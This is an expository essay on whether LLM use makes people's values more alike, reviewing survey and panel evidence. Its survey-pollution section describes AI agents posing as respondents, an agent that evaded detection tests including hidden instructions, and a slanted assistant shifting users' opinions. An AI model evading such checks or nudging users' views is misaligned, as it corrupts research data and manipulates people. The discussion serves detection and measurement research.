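support = (weight on safety × expected effect on safety) + (weight on parking × expected effect on parking)

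Suppose a resident gives safety a weight of 3 and parking a weight of 2, and expects the lane to worsen each by one point. Her support is −3 − 2 = −5. If she learns that the lane will improve safety by one point, her support becomes 3 − 2 = 1. Her opinion has reversed, but her weights, which represent her values, have not changed. A neighbor with weights of 5 and 1 would also support the lane, so people with different priorities can hold the same opinion.

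### Whether a measure captures what it claims to

Nobody can observe a value directly, so researchers can't check a measure of it against a correct answer. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A measure has construct validity if it captures the unobservable thing it is meant to capture. Researchers test this by working out what else should be true if the measure works, then checking those predictions. Predictions that hold across very different kinds of behavior are stronger evidence than predictions that hold only across similar ones.

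If moral words in a person's posts measure moral concern, they should predict questionnaire answers, judgments about particular cases and choices that require sacrifice, and they should not depend on the length of the posts or on whether the writer used a chatbot. In the Facebook posts described earlier, religious words accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's concern for purity (the square of the correlation), so they were a weak measure even before AI affected the writing. AI can also spoil a stronger measure by adding the same words to everyone's writing, and a check on text from 2015 wouldn't reveal that.

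### The argument from words to values

The argument that AI is making people's values more alike has five premises:

1. LLMs modify much of the text that people submit.
2. AI-modified text is less varied than people's own.
3. People take up its patterns and use them without AI.
4. Their opinions follow the language they have taken up.
5. Lasting changes of opinion change values.

The conclusion also requires those changes to bring people's values closer together.

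There is good evidence that people use AI to modify their writing on a large scale, though they still write most everyday messages themselves. The loss of variety is clearer in wording than in ideas, and the best evidence that people adopt AI's vocabulary covers only a few dozen words in podcasts.

The claim that opinions follow language has a different weakness, because either can evidently change without the other. Someone can start saying "delve" without changing her mind about anything, and in Williams-Ceci's experiments, people who accepted none of a slanted assistant's suggestions still shifted toward its position. Counting the words people pick up from AI may therefore be a poor way to measure how much it has changed their opinions.

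### The case that shared language narrows thought

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) makes the strongest case for the later premises. They argue that LLMs take over a part of thinking that earlier technologies left to people. Schools, books and search engines also spread common ideas, but people had to absorb an idea, fit it to what they already knew and apply it themselves, often much later. Individual differences could shape their thinking as they did this. An LLM supplies the finished reasoning along with its justification, and the same few models do this for hundreds of millions of people.

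Sourati and colleagues also draw on research about memory. When people recall an event together, they reinforce the details that someone mentions and forget the ones nobody mentions. Sourati's team expects chatbots to have this effect globally. If chatbots discussing bus lanes always mentioned emissions and never people who can't walk to the next stop, concern for those people could drop out of public thinking without anyone having rejected it. The paper's boldest claim is that LLMs may redefine what counts as credible speech, a correct perspective or good reasoning. That would change people's standards of judgment, which is close to changing their values.

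The loss would matter because people reason in different ways. Native American children from the Menominee tribe often group animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which groups whose members approached problems differently outperformed groups of the most able individuals. They accept that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder.

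But much of the paper's evidence is about the models. In one study it cites, 1,000 runs of GPT-3.5 on questionnaires about values and morality varied much less than answers from people in different cultures. This indicates what people might absorb, but doesn't show that they have absorbed it. In another, people writing with an LLM showed weaker coupling between brain regions, remembered less of their text and felt less ownership of it. That could mean they were thinking less, but people who remember less of a text also seem less likely to adopt its ideas. The paper lists the lack of longitudinal studies among its open questions. It offers plausible ways for shared language to narrow thought, but little direct evidence that it has narrowed people's unaided reasoning.

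### How rarely answers change for good

The premise about lasting changes faces a strong objection from Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They used 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same adults three times, about two years apart. People often gave different answers, and Vaisey and Kiley tested whether the changes lasted. In simplified form, they compared these models:

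settled dispositions: yₜ = U + eₜ

active updating: yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here yₜ is a person's answer in interview t, measured from the average, U is a fixed personal baseline, and eₜ is a new disturbance in each interview. Under settled dispositions, a disturbance disappears by the next interview, so answers from the first and third interviews are as similar as answers from neighboring ones. Under active updating, disturbances carry over and accumulate, so answers from interviews further apart are less similar. If the correlation between neighboring interviews is 0.6, the correlation between the first and third is only 0.36.

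Across 536 combinations of question and panel, a model of settled dispositions fit better in 71%, a model of active updating fit better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions showed active updating in all three panels. They were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home, which concern behavior or possessions rather than opinions.

A shift of opinion right after a conversation with a chatbot will probably fade, as most of the shift did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment. Vaisey and Kiley found that lasting change does occur, mostly around major public events, but their method doesn't show how many people changed. Their interviews also took place between 2006 and 2014, so they can't show what years of daily chatbot use would do.

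Even a lasting change of opinion may leave values unchanged, as with the resident who learned that the lane was safe. Values can also change and then revert. *The New State That We Are Building* cites a study of migrants whose values changed when they moved but had returned to their earlier levels two years later.

### Would stable values rule out an influence?

A skeptic could bypass all five premises and survey people's values directly. If the answers stayed the same while chatbot use rose sharply, the skeptic would conclude that AI had not influenced them.

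Some evidence suggests that people's values are fairly stable. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 from 2008 to 2020. It compared each person's ranking of nine values at the start and the end, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.61 overall, 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials, the youngest group. The study also measured how far people kept their position relative to others on each value. The correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 over the full 12 years.

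Neither statistic measures how widely people's values vary. If everyone moved halfway toward the average on every value, the differences between people would halve, but the second correlation would be 1 because each person would keep the same position relative to the others. Values can therefore appear very stable in a survey even when people have become much more alike.

Surveys are also slow. The Dutch study had gaps of up to three years and ended before ChatGPT existed. Many researchers think people form their values in adolescence and mostly keep them, though *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* calls the evidence for this scarce and largely inconclusive. If these researchers are right, AI would affect teenagers' values first, and a survey of adults might miss the effect for decades.

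The questions are also coarse, so people could keep rating care for others as very important even if chatbots changed their view of what care requires. Noise makes small changes hard to see. A correlation of 0.53 between consecutive surveys suggests that only about half of the variance in answers reflects lasting differences between people. If so, a 10% fall in the true standard deviation would lower the standard deviation of the answers by only about 5%, slightly less than a panel of 1,599 people could reliably detect.

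### When AI answers the survey

Surveys also depend on people reporting their own beliefs, as Aung (2026) points out in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*. In the survey for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used LLMs to help answer open-ended questions. Simulated LLM answers were more alike and more positive than human ones, especially about social groups.

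Answers written by a model can make people's values look more alike than they are. Suppose a model writes 30% of the answers, and its answers have the same average as people's own but only a fifth of the variance. The total variance is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 times that of people's own answers, a fall of 24% even though nobody's values have changed. If the model gave the same answers every year, it could also hide a real change.

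Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested how often survey participants use AI to answer questions and how to reduce it. In summer 2025 they surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy, and flagged those who repeatedly pasted in text or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They flagged no one in another Prolific group that was asked to agree not to use AI, but with 50 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use to an estimated 27.5% or more, but 29% of that group gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

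The flagged answers were more alike, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35 for the others. But they were also much longer, with a median of 31 words compared with 12, and length alone can raise similarity. Answers to a question about an ideal dinner guest give clearer evidence. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 people.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that complete entire surveys. Their five best tests included typing patterns and hidden instructions that only software would read. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. The rate was 6% on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. An agent built with full knowledge of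 the tests evaded the four it attempted, but it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than other respondents did (2.47 against 1.04). Removing them lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person average. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI answers had inflated the ratings. But people who use AI to fill in surveys may really think it is acceptable, so removing them may also have removed sincere opinions.

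A study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. Its detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had built an agent that passed standard survey checks, objected that outsiders can't test the detector. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings like his conflate people who get help from an LLM with agents that work alone. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction explains some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests may miss people who use an LLM for only part of an answer.

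AI survey answers are hardest to detect when the AI imitates a particular person. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared human answers from three surveys that predate modern chatbots with answers generated by LLMs. Given one AI respondent and one human, the best existing detectors would pick out the AI 79–93% of the time if it worked from the questions alone, but only about 61% of the time if it imitated a real respondent throughout the survey (guessing gives 50%). Comparing each respondent's answers with one another raised the 61% to 75%, because people skip more questions and vary more in how much they write. But at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of people, the improved method would catch only 28% of the AI respondents imitating real people.

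This evidence comes from paid online participants and mostly concerns written answers, while values surveys rely heavily on fixed scales. People whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI did worse than others on a multiple-choice question that chatbots answer easily, so many of them probably ticked the boxes themselves. AI is therefore a smaller threat to a values questionnaire in a supervised interview than to an online essay question. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered an experiment, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, that should test by the end of 2026 whether payments, technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties reduce AI answers.

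### Three invented towns

In the hypothetical town of Alder, residents use a chatbot to polish their letters about a bus lane. The letters become mild and alike, but a secret ballot shows that the town is as divided as before. Anyone who inferred values from the letters would wrongly conclude that the residents' values had converged. A survey that residents answered without AI help would avoid this error.

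The economist Timur Kuran studied such gaps between public and private preferences in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He calls it preference falsification when people misstate their preferences under social pressure. It helps explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989. Many citizens who opposed them kept quiet until enough others protested. Alder's residents face no such pressure and may not notice that their letters understate their views, but the effect on other people could be similar. Suppose ten residents oppose the lane. One will object whatever happens, another once one person has objected, a third once two have, and so on. Normally all ten speak up. If a chatbot softens the first letter so much that nobody recognizes it as an objection, the other nine won't object. Kuran also argues that views nobody voices in public can eventually disappear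 from private thought, so Alder's private disagreement might not last.

Suppose people in a town called Birch ask a chatbot whether adult children must take in an ailing parent. They still discuss the question in their own varied words, but nearly all now conclude that adult children don't have to. Measures of style would miss this change. A values survey might miss it too, because residents still rate family and independence as highly as before. Only questions about particular cases would reveal it. Researchers would then need to vary the facts, such as the quality of the local nursing home, to learn whether residents now weigh duty against independence in the same way or just share a belief about nursing homes.

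Cedar's residents learn from a chatbot that the lane gets ambulances to the hospital faster, which is true. They come to support it, use the same arguments without AI and still agree a year later. This case has every sign of influence, up to a lasting change of opinion, but the residents' values have not changed. A survey showing stable values would be accurate, but it would not show that AI had no influence. The residents' agreement is also not obviously a loss, since they have good reasons for it.

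To distinguish Cedar's agreement from deference, researchers could give some people sound arguments and others flawed ones. They could also present evidence and later tell a random half of the people that it was mistaken, which should make those who were persuaded by it reconsider. These tests are worth running because, in the experiments described earlier, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and moral advice without reasons worked about as well as advice with reasons.

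### Studies that could tell the cases apart

The most basic requirement is evidence from the same people over time, produced without AI help. Researchers could collect speech, writing, verdicts and value rankings in supervised sessions, compare texts of equal length and measure how much people differ each time. With at least three sessions, they could also use Vaisey and Kiley's method to separate lasting changes from passing ones. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) say in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that live video sessions verify answers best but require far more staff. They also count the lingering effects of earlier AI use on unaided answers as a form of pollution. A study of AI's influence on people should measure those effects rather than filter them out.

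Researchers could establish whether AI caused a change by paying a random half of the participants to give up chatbots for six months. Some of the paid participants would cheat, and some of the unpaid ones would rarely use chatbots anyway. If the payment changed use by 22 percentage points, as the policy did in the ICML peer-review experiment, the study would need about 21 times as many people to detect the same average effect of chatbot use as it would with full compliance (1/0.22²). Assigning everyone in a school or workplace to the same condition would capture some of what people pick up from friends who use AI.

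Comparing users with non-users over the same years is cheaper but less conclusive. Researchers would have to compare people of the same age, because the youngest adults in the Dutch panel changed their values most even before chatbots.

Choices that require a sacrifice would help show whether a change affects more than people's wording. Participants could divide real money among a heritage fund, a refugee charity and a civil liberties group, and researchers could measure how much the divisions differ from person to person. A single donation also reflects income and mood, so the study should include other sacrifices, such as volunteering time or giving up a parking permit. If value rankings, verdicts on particular cases and choices requiring sacrifice all became more alike among chatbot users but not among people randomly assigned to abstain, a flaw in any one measure would be an unlikely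 explanation.
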